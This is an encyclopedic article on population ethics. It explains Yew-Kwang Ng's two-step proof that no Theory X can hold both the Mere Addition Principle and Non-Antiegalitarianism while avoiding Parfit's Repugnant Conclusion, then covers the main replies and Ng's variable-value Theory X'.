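# Yew-Kwang Ng's proof that Parfit's Theory X is impossible

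## Parfit's Theory X and Ng's proof that it cannot exist

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit used the name Theory X for a theory he was looking for but had not found. It would rank possible populations, even those of different sizes, without implying a conclusion that most people find incredible. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng argued in *What should we do about future generations?* (1989) that no such theory can exist. Two principles that seem very hard to dispute, one about adding happy people and one about sharing a larger total equally, together imply the conclusion that Parfit most wanted to avoid. The proof has two steps and needs only simple arithmetic.

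Both works belong to population ethics and discuss population axiology, the ranking of possible populations as better or worse, where the populations may differ in how many people exist and who those people are. *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Ethics (2011)* describes the task as ordering populations by the relations "is better than" and "is as good as". "Better" here is not a judgment of anyone's conduct. In Parfit's example, it would have been better if the Lisbon earthquake had not occurred, though no one's wrongdoing caused it.

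Such a ranking needs a measure of how well each life goes. Ng measures utility in "utils" and argues in *Welfarism and Utilitarianism* (1990) that happiness is the only rational ultimate objective. Parfit uses the term "quality of life" and leaves open what it consists in. The proof requires only that this measure be comparable between people and have a zero. In *An Impossibility Theorem for Welfarist Axiologies* (2000), Arrhenius sets the zero at the welfare of a life with no good or bad components, which for a hedonist means a life without pleasure or pain. A life above zero is worth living, and one only just above zero is barely worth living.

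### The total and average principles

The simplest axiology is the total principle, under which the better population is the one with more total utility. A million people at 100 utils each have 100 million utils in total. A billion people at 1 util each have a billion, so the second population is better under the total principle, although everyone in it is far worse off. Even if the first population were happier, a large enough population at 1 util each would have more total utility.

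Parfit gave the name "Repugnant Conclusion" to the claim that, for any population of at least ten billion people with a very high quality of life, some much larger population would be better, even though its members' lives are barely worth living. He compared the larger population to a heap of bottles that each hold a single drop of milk but together may hold the most milk. In *Overpopulation and the Quality of Life* (2004), an essay first published in 1986, the people in the larger population never suffer, but all they have is "muzak and potatoes". The world's resources would never allow a choice between two such populations. Parfit did not think this rescued the total principle, because we can imagine the choice, and a wrong answer in a case we can imagine counts against a principle.

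Under the average principle, the better population is the one with greater utility per person. This avoids the Repugnant Conclusion but has troubling implications about adding people. Suppose that Adam and Eve have wonderful lives and are the only people who ever live. If a billion billion others with lives almost as good were added, without affecting Adam and Eve, the average would fall, so the outcome would be worse on this principle. The same is true of adding anyone less happy than the average, however happy that person is. And because the average includes everyone who ever lives, whether it is good to have a child depends partly on how well the ancient Egyptians lived. Parfit objected that "research in Egyptology cannot be relevant to our decision whether to have children".

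Average welfare can fall even when newcomers benefit everyone already there. If a thousand people have a welfare level of 90, and the arrival of another thousand at 60 lifts the first group to 100, nobody is worse off and every life is well worth living, but the average drops from 90 to 80. The average principle can also wrongly favour adding lives of suffering. In a case Parfit called Hell Three, most people live in torment, and any children they have will suffer slightly less than they do. Having the children raises the average, so the principle implies that they ought to have them.

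### What Theory X had to do

Parfit concluded that the best theory must give weight both to how well people live and to how many live. Beard and Kaczmarek, in *On Theory X and What Matters Most*, quote his four requirements for Theory X. It must solve the Non-Identity Problem and the Mere Addition Paradox, and it must avoid the Repugnant Conclusion and the Absurd Conclusion.

Parfit's search for Theory X began with the Non-Identity Problem. Over a century or two, a choice of policy changes who meets whom, and so who is born. If people today use up the world's resources, those who live in three centuries will be worse off than the people who would otherwise have lived. But they will be different people, and if their lives are worth living they have no complaint, since they would never have existed under the other policy. The policy is worse for no one, yet it still seems objectionable. For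 cases where the same number of people would live either way, Parfit had the principle that it would be bad if those who live are worse off than those who would have lived. He called the wider principle that would also cover different numbers "Theory X".

Trying to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion by capping the value that extra happy lives can add within any one period leads to the Absurd Conclusion. A similar cap on suffering is hard to justify, because another person in agony is always just as bad. In an enormous population, nearly everyone might have a superb life while one person in every ten billion has a disease that makes life not worth living. If all these people live in the same century, the value of the happy lives reaches its cap while the suffering continues to add up, so the outcome counts as very bad. If the same lives are spread over many centuries, with ten billion people in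 each, the outcome counts as very good, even though only the dates differ.

### The Mere Addition Paradox

The remaining demand concerns three outcomes. In A, everyone has a very high quality of life. A+ contains the same people with the same lives, plus a second group of equal size whose lives are worse but still well worth living. Neither group knows that the other exists. Parfit imagines them on either side of the Atlantic before anyone had crossed it, so that the inequality isn't due to social injustice. B has as many people as A+, all with the same quality of life, which is lower than in A but higher than the average in A+.

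Parfit thought that most of us hold three beliefs about these outcomes. The first is that A+ is not worse than A, because it is hard to claim that the extra people, who burden no one, should never have lived. The second is that B is better than A+, because the worse-off half gains more than the better-off half loses, and the result is more equal. To deny this, one would have to say that the condition of the best-off matters most. The third is that B is worse than A, because it has twice as many people, all of them worse off than the people in A. These beliefs contradict one another, because if B is better than A+, and A+ is not worse than A, then B cannot be worse than A.

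Parfit denied that repeating the argument with ever larger populations, from C to Z, would show that Z, where lives are barely worth living, is not worse than A. Each round establishes only that the next population is *not worse* than the last, and "not worse than" is not transitive when comparisons are rough. He gave the example of a literary prize with one novelist and two poets as candidates. The first poet is not worse than the novelist, and the novelist is not worse than the second poet, but the first poet may still be slightly worse than the second. Similarly, C may be not worse than B, and B not worse than A, while C is worse than A. So the paradox, he wrote, cannot force us "even to a weakened form of the Repugnant Conclusion".

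### Ng's two principles

Ng turned the first two of these beliefs into general rules. The Mere Addition Principle holds that adding any number of people with positive utility, while leaving everyone else's utility unchanged, does not make an outcome worse. Ng attributed this principle to Parfit, and Arrhenius grants that *Reasons and Persons* gives that impression. But Arrhenius reports that Parfit, in personal communication, expressed doubts about cases where the added people are much worse off than the rest, which is the kind of case Ng's proof relies on.

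Ng himself added Non-Antiegalitarianism to the list. In the wording that Hyde (2023) reproduces in *Rejection of the Impossibility Theorem for Theory X*, the principle compares two alternatives with "the same set of individuals". If everyone in one alternative has the same level of utility, and its total utility is higher than the other's, then it is better, other things being equal. Because the people are the same, a higher total also means a higher average. The principle therefore applies only when the alternative with the higher total and average is also at least as equal as the other, so one can accept it without deciding how much equality is worth when it conflicts with the total.

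The clause about the same set of individuals narrows the principle a good deal, because it excludes every case in which one group of people replaces another. Arrhenius points out that Ng, in discussing the principle, also applies it to populations made up of different people. Arrhenius's own version drops the clause and requires only that the populations be equal in size. The narrow wording is enough for the proof, since the levelling step keeps everyone who was there before.

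### The proof

Ng's example has three outcomes. A contains a billion people with an average of a billion utils. A+ contains those people, just as well off, and a billion trillion more with 1 util each. E contains the same people as A+, each with 1.01 utils.

| Outcome | People | Utility per person | Total utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10⁹ | 10⁹ on average | 10¹⁸ |
| A+ | 10⁹ + 10²¹ | 10⁹ on average for the original people, 1 for the rest | about 1.001 × 10²¹ |
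| E | 10⁹ + 10²¹ | 1.01 for everyone | about 1.01 × 10²¹ |

A+ differs from A only by the addition of people with positive utility, so by the Mere Addition Principle it is not worse than A. E has the same people as A+, a higher total and perfect equality, so by Non-Antiegalitarianism it is better than A+. It follows that E is better than A, or at the very least not worse. But a life at 1.01 utils is barely worth living, and the people in A have almost a billion times as much. A theory that includes both principles cannot avoid the Repugnant Conclusion, and so, in the words of Ng's abstract, "Theory X does not exist". The Non-Identity Problem and the Absurd Conclusion play no part in the argument. (Ng did not regard the result as a disaster, because he was willing to accept the Repugnant Conclusion.)

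The particular numbers do not matter. Let A have n people whose average utility is h. Choose a target level e for the final population, as close to zero as you like, and a level d for the newcomers that is lower than e but still positive. If m newcomers arrive, the total in A+ is nh + md, and the total in E is (n + m)e. Non-Antiegalitarianism applies as soon as the second figure exceeds the first, which happens when

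m > n(h − e)/(e − d).

With Ng's figures the right-hand side is about 10²⁰, so he added roughly ten times as many people as he needed. A reader who thinks 1.01 utils is still a tolerable life can set e to 0.01 and d to 0.005. This raises the number of people needed only to about 2 × 10²⁰, which is still fewer than Ng added.

As d shrinks towards zero, the threshold falls towards n(h − e)/e, the point at which the total in E overtakes the total in A. The proof therefore works, with a low enough d, for any larger population that includes the people of A, has everyone at one lower, positive level, and has a greater total than A. In all these cases, the two principles together give the same ranking as the total principle, although neither compares the totals of populations of different sizes.

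Parfit's belief that lives are only roughly comparable in quality does little to weaken the proof. The number of newcomers can be as large as we like, so the combined gain can be made to exceed the combined loss by a factor of ten, as Ng in effect did, or by a factor of a million. A critic would have to argue that no number of tiny gains could outweigh the loss, which disputes Non-Antiegalitarianism rather than the precision of the measurement.

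### What the logic needs

The strength of the conclusion depends on two assumptions about "better than". Transitivity holds that if one outcome is at least as good as a second, and the second is at least as good as a third, then the first is at least as good as the third. Completeness holds that of any two outcomes, either one is better or they are equally good, so no pair is incomparable. Given completeness, "A+ is not worse than A" means "A+ is at least as good as A", and by transitivity E is better than A. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Repugnant Conclusion* also attaches the completeness condition to Parfit's paradox, in which B is better than A "given full comparability among populations".

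Without completeness, the proof still shows that E is not worse than A. Suppose that E were worse than A. Since E is better than A+, A would then be better than A+, which contradicts the Mere Addition Principle. Strictly, this falls short of the Repugnant Conclusion, according to which the huge drab population is *better*. Ng held that it must still count as an instance, and this seems right, because most people want to say that E is much worse than A, and the proof rules that out. Those who think that adding happy people makes an outcome better, rather than merely not worse, are committed to the full Repugnant Conclusion, since for them transitivity alone makes E better than A.

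Transitivity itself is harder to give up, though a few philosophers have rejected it to avoid Ng's result. Without transitivity, the two principles still rank A+ against A and E against A+, but no ranking of E against A follows.

### One step or many

Ng's argument has the same structure as the Mere Addition Paradox, an addition followed by a levelling, but his addition is much larger. Parfit doubles the population, which lowers the quality of life only a little, so he would have to repeat the argument many times to reach lives barely worth living. The example of the poets and the novelist shows how such a chain of "not worse than" judgements can break. Ng adds a trillion people for every original person and reaches such lives in one round, so he doesn't need the chain. Even if the ranking is incomplete, he arrives at the weakened form of the Repugnant Conclusion that Parfit thought the paradox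 could not force us to accept.

The drawback is that Ng's proof involves a much harsher levelling than Parfit's paradox. When A+ becomes B in Parfit's paradox, the two groups are the same size, and each worse-off person gains more than each better-off person loses. When A+ becomes E in Ng's proof, a billion people lose practically everything they had, and each of the others gains a hundredth of a util. The total gain is about ten times the total loss, but it is easier to hesitate over E than over B. *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Ethics* lists Ng's argument beside Parfit's paradox as an informal proof of a similar result "with stronger assumptions", and the harsher levelling is probably what makes them stronger.

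In the second paradox of *Overpopulation and the Quality of Life*, Parfit starts from a version of A+ with ten billion people, all extremely well off. He compares it with Alpha, in which all of them are even better off and many groups of extra people live at a lower level. He argues that Alpha is better than A+, since everyone in A+ gains and the inequality is, all things considered, no worse. In the next outcome, Beta, the best-off group in Alpha has lost a little, and an equally large worse-off group has gained much more. Similar steps lead through the Greek alphabet to Omega, and repeating the sequence eventually leads to Omega 100, where everyone's life is barely worth living. Each outcome is better than the one before, so rough comparability can't block the argument. No step requires anyone to give up very much, whereas one of the two comparisons in Ng's proof requires a billion people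 to give up nearly everything.

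## Which premise to reject, or whether to accept the conclusion

To avoid the Repugnant Conclusion, one has to reject the Mere Addition Principle, Non-Antiegalitarianism, or one of the assumptions about "better than". Ng accepted the conclusion instead. Philosophers have tried each of these options, but those who reject a premise most often reject Mere Addition.

### Rejecting Mere Addition

Arrhenius notes that Ng recommended rejecting the Mere Addition Principle to anyone who cannot accept the Repugnant Conclusion, and Ng's Theory X' does reject it. Parfit seems to have been willing to do the same. As a referee for Arrhenius's paper, he wrote that when the extra people have lives only just worth living, most people "find it easy to believe" that A+ is worse than A. The principle is also not among his four requirements for Theory X. One of those requirements is to solve the Mere Addition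 Paradox, but a theory can do that by denying that adding happy people is always harmless. "Theory X does not exist" is therefore too strong a claim about the theory Parfit was looking for. Ng proved that no theory can include both of his principles and avoid the Repugnant Conclusion, but it is doubtful that Parfit ever required both.

The usual reason for ranking A+ below A is inequality. A mere addition can bring great inequality into a population that had none, as Arrhenius observes in *Population Ethics and Conflict-of-Value Imprecision*. Ng replies that if the inequality made the original people feel worse off, their utility would fall, and the example would no longer be a mere addition. This answers an egalitarian who worries about what inequality does to people. But someone who thinks inequality is bad in itself can accept that nobody in A+ suffers from it and still rank A+ below A.

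Ng doubts that unequal utility is bad in itself. He suspects that people who think it is are double-counting the fact that an extra pound adds less utility to a rich life than to a poor one. They allow for this when they convert incomes into utils, then discount the utils of the well-off for the same reason. Huemer (2012), in *Against Equality and Priority*, derives the claim that equality has no intrinsic value from three premises: that a world is better if it is better for every individual who exists in either world, that a world with higher average utility, higher total utility and no more inequality is better, and that "better than" is transitive. An egalitarian who rejects Mere Addition can also reject the first premise, so the derivation need not persuade her, but it shows what she has to give up.

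The drawback is easier to see in a variant of the proof from Huemer's *In Defence of Repugnance* (2008). World A has a million people at 100. In A+ the same million are at 101, and 99 million others are at 1. In Z all 100 million are at 3. Every original person gains from the move from A to A+, and the newcomers have lives worth having. Anyone who ranks A+ below A must say that a change can be for the worse even though everyone who would exist in either world would prefer it out of self-interest. An egalitarian can still rank them that way, since A+ is very unequal and the original people gain only one unit each. But Huemer's version also removes a weakness in Ng's, the need for completeness, because A+ is now better than A and not merely no worse.

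### Neutrality about making happy people

The philosopher Jan Narveson suggested a different attitude to the newcomers, writing that we are "in favour of making people happy, but neutral about making happy ...". This might seem to block the proof by giving the newcomers' happiness no weight.

Ng argued in 1990 that being neutral about adding happy people doesn't avoid the problem. If we are neutral in this sense, A+ and A are equally good. By Non-Antiegalitarianism, E is better than A+, so by transitivity E is better than A. This neutrality implies that adding happy people never makes an outcome worse, so it can't be a way of rejecting Mere Addition. It also supports a stronger conclusion than Mere Addition does, because it rules out A+ and A being incomparable.

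Narveson can avoid the conclusion, but only by giving up transitivity. In Huemer's reconstruction of his view, one world is better than another only if it is better for someone. The people of A are much worse off in E. The newcomers have no level of welfare in A, so E can't be better *for them* than A. So, compared directly, A is better than E, even though E is better than A+ and A+ is as good as A. Ng would deny the step about the newcomers. He treats an unborn person as like a person at zero, and holds that raising someone from zero to 50 utils is equivalent to adding a person with 50, provided no one else is affected.

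Ignoring people who might never exist has awkward results elsewhere too. Ng points out that we would have to choose human extinction if it made everyone now alive slightly happier. Huemer gives a worse case, in which we could make present people slightly better off by creating ten billion people who live in constant agony. The sufferers have no welfare level in the world without them, so on this view their existence is not worse for them, and the change is an improvement. Narveson could treat suffering differently from happiness, but he would then need to explain why a miserable life makes an outcome worse if a happy one doesn't make it better.

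### Rejecting Non-Antiegalitarianism

Huemer defends this premise by elimination. E has higher total and average utility than A+, and both count in its favour. So E could fail to be better only if equalising utility did some harm, and almost no one thinks equality is intrinsically bad. However, the premise fails on at least one precise theory.

Sider (1991), in *Might theory X be a theory of diminishing marginal value?*, argued that some compromises between the total and average principles can satisfy Mere Addition. Arrhenius sets out Sider's example, principle GV, which weights lives by rank. List the people with positive utility from the best off to the worst off, and choose a number k between 0 and 1. The value of the population is

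GV = u₁ + ku₂ + k²u₃ + …

where u₁ is the utility of the best-off person, u₂ that of the next, and so on. Lives with negative utility go in a separate list that starts with the worst, and the same weights apply.

Adding a happy person never lowers this score, because once the newcomer is ranked, the person at each rank is at least as well off as whoever held that rank before. If everyone has the same utility Q, the score stays below Q/(1 − k) however many people there are. With k = 0.5, a population at 1.01 utils each always scores below 2.02, while Ng's A scores at least a billion, because someone in it has at least a billion utils. GV therefore satisfies Mere Addition and avoids the Repugnant Conclusion, so by Ng's proof it must violate Non-Antiegalitarianism.

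It does so with as few as two people. Let k be 0.5, and compare a pair at 10 utils each with a pair at 11 and 8.5. The equal pair scores 10 + 5 = 15. The unequal pair scores 11 + 4.25 = 15.25, so GV ranks it higher, even though its total is 19.5 rather than 20. In general, raising the better-off person by x and lowering the other by z changes the score by x − kz. Whenever x lies between kz and z, the total falls and the score rises. Arrhenius shows that this can happen with any equal population of two or more happy people, whatever the value of k.

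The separate lists also cause a problem. Suppose a huge population lives in torment, and we can add two people, one in the same torment and one with a life barely worth living. The extra tormented life comes so far down its list that it counts for almost nothing, while the barely good life is the only one on the other list and counts in full. GV therefore implies that adding both is better than adding neither. Sider did not advocate the principle, because of its "rather extreme results with respect to distributive justice". But GV does show that Ng's second premise is needed, since Mere Addition alone does not lead to the Repugnant Conclusion.

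Parfit gave Arrhenius another reason to doubt the premise, suggesting that it may be unconvincing when the good things in life are of much worse quality in the equal population. This fits the view he called Perfectionism, on which no gain to the people affected, however large, can make up for losing one of the best things in life. If E is a world of muzak and potatoes, the move from A+ to E destroys all the art, science and deep friendship in A+, and a gain of a hundredth of a util for everyone else may seem too small to make up for that.

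Beard and Kaczmarek report that Parfit called the view "crazy". One difficulty is where to draw the line. Parfit's example was the loss of Mozart's music, but Haydn's is only slightly inferior, and other composers' is only slightly inferior to Haydn's. Huemer can't see how a small difference in quality could mean that no amount of the lesser music would make up for losing the better. He adds that, on this view, letting a few people hear Mozart might matter more than food, shelter and medical care for millions.

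Arrhenius has a simpler reply. He stipulates that the good things are of the same quality in both populations and that only their distribution differs, since Non-Antiegalitarianism includes the clause "other things being equal". The question of whether a world like E can meet this stipulation comes up again with Parfit's later proposal.

### Giving up transitivity

The philosopher Larry Temkin has argued that "better than" may not be transitive, because how good an outcome is can depend on what we compare it with. Ng discusses Temkin's example about equality, illustrated here with figures. In a population of four million, half well off and half badly off, raising one million of the badly off to the higher level increases equality. Doubling the resulting population gives six million well off and two million badly off. Doubling doesn't change the degree of inequality, so these eight million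 should also be more equal than the original four million. But adding four million well-off people to the original population would produce the same outcome, and Temkin thinks most people would rightly deny that this improves equality.

One could similarly say that inequality counts against A+ when we compare it with E but not when we compare it with A, since the inequality in A+ comes only from adding people. Ng replies that the final distribution is better than the original one however it came about. If seeing so many more fortunate people makes the badly off feel worse, their utility is lower and we are comparing a different distribution. He assumes that we can judge an outcome from its utilities alone, which Temkin denies.

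One of Huemer's two independent arguments for transitivity is that someone who prefers E to A+, A+ to A, and A to E would pay a little for each exchange and end up where she began, with less money and willing to repeat the exchanges. Some philosophers reply that it isn't always rational to choose the better of two options, but the only grounds Huemer finds for this already assume intransitivity.

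His other argument does not depend on anyone's choices. Suppose four unrelated things form a circle, with P better than Q, Q better than R, R better than S, and S better than P. Having P and R together is then better than having Q and S, because P is better than Q and R is better than S. But having Q and S is also better than having P and R, because Q is better than R and S is better than P. Each combination is better than the other, which is absurd. Anyone who rejects this argument has to deny that two unrelated improvements add up to an improvement, and that seems a lot to give up to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion.

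### Giving up completeness

Parfit rejected Temkin's approach and instead denied that all comparisons of value are precise. Masny (2019), in *On Parfit's Wide Dual Person-Affecting Principle*, notes that Parfit's posthumous paper argues at length against making the goodness of outcomes depend on comparisons. On his view, Bach and Einstein, for instance, could not be *exactly* equal as geniuses, but they might be "imprecisely equal". This relation is not transitive, as with the novelist and the two poets.

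In a 2014 lecture, Parfit traced the imprecision to differences in population size. This does little to answer Ng's proof, because A+ and E contain the same number of people, so E still can't be worse than A. After criticism from Arrhenius, Parfit instead traced the imprecision to conflicts between values, which can arise between populations of the same size. A levelled population may be better in total utility and equality but worse in the quality of the best lives, and so only imprecisely equal to the population before it. This would block the step from A+ to E.

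Parfit applied the idea of imprecision to a gradual sequence in which the best lives fall only from 101 to 99 at the relevant step. He conceded that it was implausible to find a serious conflict of values there, but thought the Repugnant Conclusion harder to believe. If imprecision has a place anywhere, it is in a step like Ng's levelling, where the best lives fall from around a billion utils to 1.01. But Ng's proof is not the only route to the conclusion, and Arrhenius raises several objections to using imprecision in the gradual version.

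When the best-off fall from 101 to 99, the others rise from 95 to 99, and they may well gain more of the best things than the best-off lose. Or perhaps nobody loses any of the best things, and the levelling only spreads pain more evenly. Neither case involves an obvious conflict between values. Even if the comparison is imprecise when one person loses a little and one other person gains as much or more, that imprecision should disappear as more people gain.

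Arrhenius's most damaging point is that a life barely worth living can still contain the best things in life. Someone might have sixty splendid years followed by twenty years of horrible suffering that nearly cancel them out. Parfit recognised a world of such people, called it Roller-Coaster Z, and set it aside. If E were like this, the people of A could keep their art and friendships, so the loss of the best things would be no reason to resist the levelling. Parfit might accept the Repugnant Conclusion for roller-coaster lives and resist it only for drab ones. But we can always imagine an equally large drab population in which everyone is slightly better off than the roller-coaster people. It is very hard to deny that this drab world is better than the roller-coaster world, and so better than A as well.

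### Accepting the conclusion

Ng found the Repugnant Conclusion "really compelling" and recommended the total principle for impartial comparisons between future generations. To explain why others find the conclusion repugnant, he asked readers to compare three worlds.

| World | People | Utils each | Total utils |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solitary | 1 | 100 billion | 10¹¹ |
| Familiar | 1 billion | 200 | 2 × 10¹¹ |
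| Crowded | 1 billion billion | 0.001 | 10¹⁵ |

Ng thought that most people prefer the familiar world to both of the others. In choosing it over the solitary world, they accept an average utility 500 million times lower for a total twice as high. Yet they reject the crowded world, where the average is only 200,000 times lower than in the familiar world and the total is 5,000 times higher. Ng attributed this to a failure to grasp large numbers or to "misplaced partiality". The familiar world looks like ours, and we don't want to give up either its population or its standard of living. He argued that if the familiar world is better than the solitary one, the crowded world must be much better than the familiar one.

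This is a good challenge to anyone who thinks in ratios, but it doesn't show that everyone is partial. One can consistently hold that a life of 200 utils is good, that a billion good lives are better than one, and that lives of 0.001 utils add almost nothing.

Ng thinks partiality is sometimes acceptable. His 1990 article represents a person's preferences by the formula u = w + av, where w is the person's own welfare, v is the sum of everyone else's, and a is the weight given to other people. A purely self-interested person has an a of 0, and an ideally moral person has an a of 1, though Ng doubts that even saints average 1 over a long period. He calls it "perfectly logical" to believe that society should maximise total utility while having an a close to 0 in private life. Similarly, he thinks existing people as a group may favour themselves over people who might be born, while accepting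 that the total principle is the correct ideal. This partiality doesn't apply to choices that affect only the far future, because everyone affected is unborn.

To apply the formula to the proof, suppose that the billion people in A must decide whether to bring about E. They would lose about 10¹⁸ utils, and the newcomers would gain about 1.01 × 10²¹. The people in A should refuse only if their a is below roughly one thousandth. With a million times as many newcomers, a would have to be below a billionth. Unless a is exactly zero, some number of newcomers is enough, so although a low a can explain reluctance, it can't explain the conviction that no number would be enough.

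Plain partiality also fails to explain the preference for A when we belong to neither world. If A and E were populations in a distant galaxy, with none of our descendants in either, most people would probably still say that A is better. Huemer's version of the diagnosis allows for this. On his account, we tend to imagine living in each world and ask which we would prefer, without considering how many people there are, even when we know that our own preference is irrelevant. This doesn't fit Ng's example perfectly, since anyone who imagined living in each world ought to choose the world with one person, who has 100 billion utils. Perhaps we instead imagine ourselves in the familiar world and ask what we would lose by leaving it.

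Huemer adds other sources of error. A million years and a billion years feel much the same to us. We also misjudge how small quantities add up. Most people guess that a sheet of paper a thousandth of an inch thick, folded in half fifty times, would be less than a hundred feet thick, but it would be about 18 million miles thick. And we may picture a slightly bad life when we mean to picture a slightly good one. These are reasons to distrust the intuition, but they don't make the conclusion true. In Huemer's example, Z has only a hundred people at level 3 for each person at level 100 in A, and a reader who still prefers A has not obviously failed to grasp that ratio.

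Ng also thinks we are biased towards people who already exist. Suppose a couple with two children ask a friend whether to have a third, who would have a good life but leave them slightly worse off. "Better not" seems reasonable advice. Twenty years later, the friend says in front of the daughter that it would have been better if she had never been born. This remark seems unreasonable and offensive, even though everything has turned out as the friend expected.

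Masny shows that even the best version of Parfit's last published principle implies the Repugnant Conclusion, though he thinks it makes the conclusion more justifiable to accept. On this principle, an outcome is better in one way if it benefits people more in total, and better in another way if it benefits each person more. Parfit compared a million people at level 1,000 with 100 billion at level 1. The larger population has a hundred times the total, but each person in the smaller one has a thousand times as much, so he judged the smaller one better. But the larger population can keep growing while the difference between individual lives stays fixed. If a ratio decides the comparison when it is ten times the other, ten trillion people at level 1 would be better than Parfit's million.

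*What Should We Agree on about the Repugnant Conclusion?* (Zuber, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2021) is a joint statement with 29 signatories, most of them philosophers and economists, including Ng and Masny. They agree that a theory can be adequate even if it implies the conclusion. They add that the fact that the conclusion follows from many plausible principles is no reason to doubt that ethics is coherent, and that other properties of a theory may prove decisive. The signatories do not endorse the conclusion, and they disagree about the reasons for their common position. Some distrust the intuition, some read the impossibility proofs as arguments *for* the conclusion, and others doubt that "a life worth living" is well enough defined for anyone to judge it. Their common position is much weaker than Ng's own, but it removes the demand that a theory avoid the conclusion, which made his proof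 look like bad news. The statement also quotes a late remark of Parfit's: "We cannot justifiably reject strong arguments merely by claiming that their conclusions are implausible." The signatories admit that he might never have agreed with them.

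## Theory X': total utility dampened by population size

Ng thought the total principle was right for impartial comparisons, but he also proposed Theory X' for readers who cannot accept the Repugnant Conclusion. Theory X' keeps Non-Antiegalitarianism and gives up the Mere Addition Principle, though Ng believed it does so only "in less compelling cases". Most criticism of X' concerns whether those cases are less compelling.

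### From Hurka's curves to Ng's formula

The idea came from the philosopher Thomas Hurka, who started from the thought, in *Value and population size* (1983), that adding people has more value when there are few than when there are many. As Sider recounts, Hurka drew an analogy with endangered species, whose last few members we make great efforts to save partly because there are so few of them. If the same is true of people, adding happy people to a nearly empty world improves it a good deal, while a crowded world gets much better only if its people live better. Hurka drew a graph of value against population size, with a separate curve for each level of average utility. Principles of this kind, called variable-value principles, act like the total principle for small populations and like the average principle for large ones.

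Ng gave the idea a precise form in 1986, when he proposed multiplying average utility by a function of population size. Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson (2001), in *The Axiomatic Approach to Population Ethics*, point out that both of the older principles belong to this family. If the function is the population size n itself, the product is total utility, and if the function is a constant, the ranking is the same as the average principle's. Theory X', from Ng's 1989 paper, lies between the two:

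value = f(n) × average utility, where f(n) = 1 + k + k² + … + kⁿ⁻¹ = (1 − kⁿ)/(1 − k)

and k is a number between 0 and 1. The first person adds 1 to f, the second adds k, the third k², and so on. With k = 0.9, f is 1 for one person, 1.9 for two, about 6.5 for ten and 9.9997 for a hundred. It never reaches 10, because its limit is 1/(1 − k).

The Repugnant Conclusion is blocked because f has an upper limit, not just because its growth slows. If f were the square root of n, it would also grow ever more slowly, but without limit. A population at 1 util each would then be better than one at 100 utils each if it were more than 10,000 times as large.

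### How X' escapes the proof

Theory X' satisfies Non-Antiegalitarianism because two populations of the same size have the same f, so the one with the higher average is better. It avoids the Repugnant Conclusion because a population whose members each have e utils scores less than e/(1 − k), however large it is, and a population of excellent lives can score more.

With k = 0.9, population A in Ng's proof scores 10 billion, A+ scores about 10.01 and E scores 10.1. E is better than A+, so the levelling step holds. But A+ is vastly worse than A under Theory X', even though it only adds a billion trillion people with lives worth living.

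X' largely meets Parfit's other requirements. When two outcomes contain the same number of people, X' ranks the one in which people are better off higher, even if the outcomes contain different people. An outcome's value doesn't depend on when people live, so spreading the same lives over more centuries makes no difference, and X' avoids the Absurd Conclusion. Arrhenius reports Ng's suggestion that, apart from Mere Addition, X' may be exactly the theory Parfit was looking for.

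### When a happy newcomer makes things worse

Under X', a newcomer raises f but may lower the average. Suppose that n people at u utils each are joined by n more at v. Since f(2n) is (1 + kⁿ) times f(n), the score changes from f(n)u to f(n)(1 + kⁿ)(u + v)/2. This is a fall whenever

v < u(1 − kⁿ)/(1 + kⁿ).

The right-hand side is always positive, so for any k, adding some happy people lowers the score. With k = 0.9 and one person at 100, a second person must have at least 5.3 utils to avoid lowering the score. This minimum rises quickly as the population grows. A person added to ten people at 100 needs about 44 utils, and one added to a hundred people at 100 needs 99.97.

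Arrhenius showed that this leads to what he named the Sadistic Conclusion, that it can be better to add people with negative utility than people with positive utility. In his example, k is 0.9 and the original population is one person with utility 100.

| Who is added | Average utility | f(n) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 100 | 1 | 100 |
| Two people at +1 | 34 | 2.71 | about 92 |
| One person at −1 | 49.5 | 1.9 | about 94 |

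Both additions make the outcome worse, but adding the two happy people makes it worse than adding the unhappy one does.

The added people in this example all have utilities close to zero, but larger populations give more disturbing results. Suppose a million people have 100 utils each, again with k = 0.9. Adding another million at 98 lowers the average to 99. Adding 5,000 people at −50, whose lives are much worse than nothing, lowers it only to about 99.25. Since f is practically at its limit in both cases, X' ranks adding the 5,000 wretched people above adding the million very happy ones. With a larger k, the same problem arises, but only at larger population sizes.

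### Populations in misery

The same formula gives strange results when most people's lives are bad. A population of one person at −100 scores −100. Adding a second person at −5 makes the average −52.5 and f 1.9, so the score rises to −99.75. Under X', creating someone whose life is worse than no life at all can therefore be an improvement. Even adding someone at −99 to a hundred people at −100 would raise the score.

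Arrhenius sees this as a reason to doubt that X' is what Parfit was looking for, because Parfit rejected the average principle over a case of this kind, Hell Three. The limit on f also caps how bad suffering can be. With k = 0.9, a hundred people at −100 score −999.97, and no number of people in the same torment can score below −1,000, so ten billion people in agony would be barely worse than a hundred. Parfit thought any such cap was hard to justify.

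Hurka later suggested a repair, described by Blackorby and colleagues, that uses the dampened formula when average utility is above zero and the plain total otherwise. This removes the problem just described, because more suffering then always makes a miserable population worse, and the limit on f applies only where the average is positive. It does not remove the Sadistic Conclusion, since the averages in Arrhenius's example are all positive.

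### Choosing k

Ng knew that X' violates Mere Addition. He defended it by choosing a k close to 1, so that f grows almost in proportion to population size until the population is very large. Mere Addition then holds in the cases he found most compelling, where the added people are not much worse off than the rest and "the number of pre-existing people has not become very large".

The cost is that X' moves closer to the total principle. If n people have h utils each, some larger population at e utils each is better whenever

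e > h(1 − kⁿ).

As k approaches 1, the right-hand side approaches zero. The table applies this to ten billion people, the population in Parfit's statement of the Repugnant Conclusion, at 100 utils each.

| 1 − k | Utils a single newcomer needs to avoid making things worse | Level above which some larger population would be better |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁹ | 99.95 | 99.995 |
| 10⁻¹⁰ | 41.8 | 63.2 |
| 10⁻¹² | 0.5 | 1.0 |
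| 10⁻¹⁴ | 0.005 | 0.01 |

Both thresholds fall as k approaches 1, and once k is close enough to 1, the second is about twice the first. Anyone who wants newcomers at half a util to be harmless must therefore accept that enough people at just over 1 util would be better than ten billion at 100. At 2 utils, about 690 billion people would be enough, compared with 500 billion under the total principle. Strictly speaking, X' still avoids the Repugnant Conclusion, because for any fixed k there are lives so poor that no number of them would be better than the original ten billion. But with k this close to 1, only lives at less than a hundredth of the original level are that poor.

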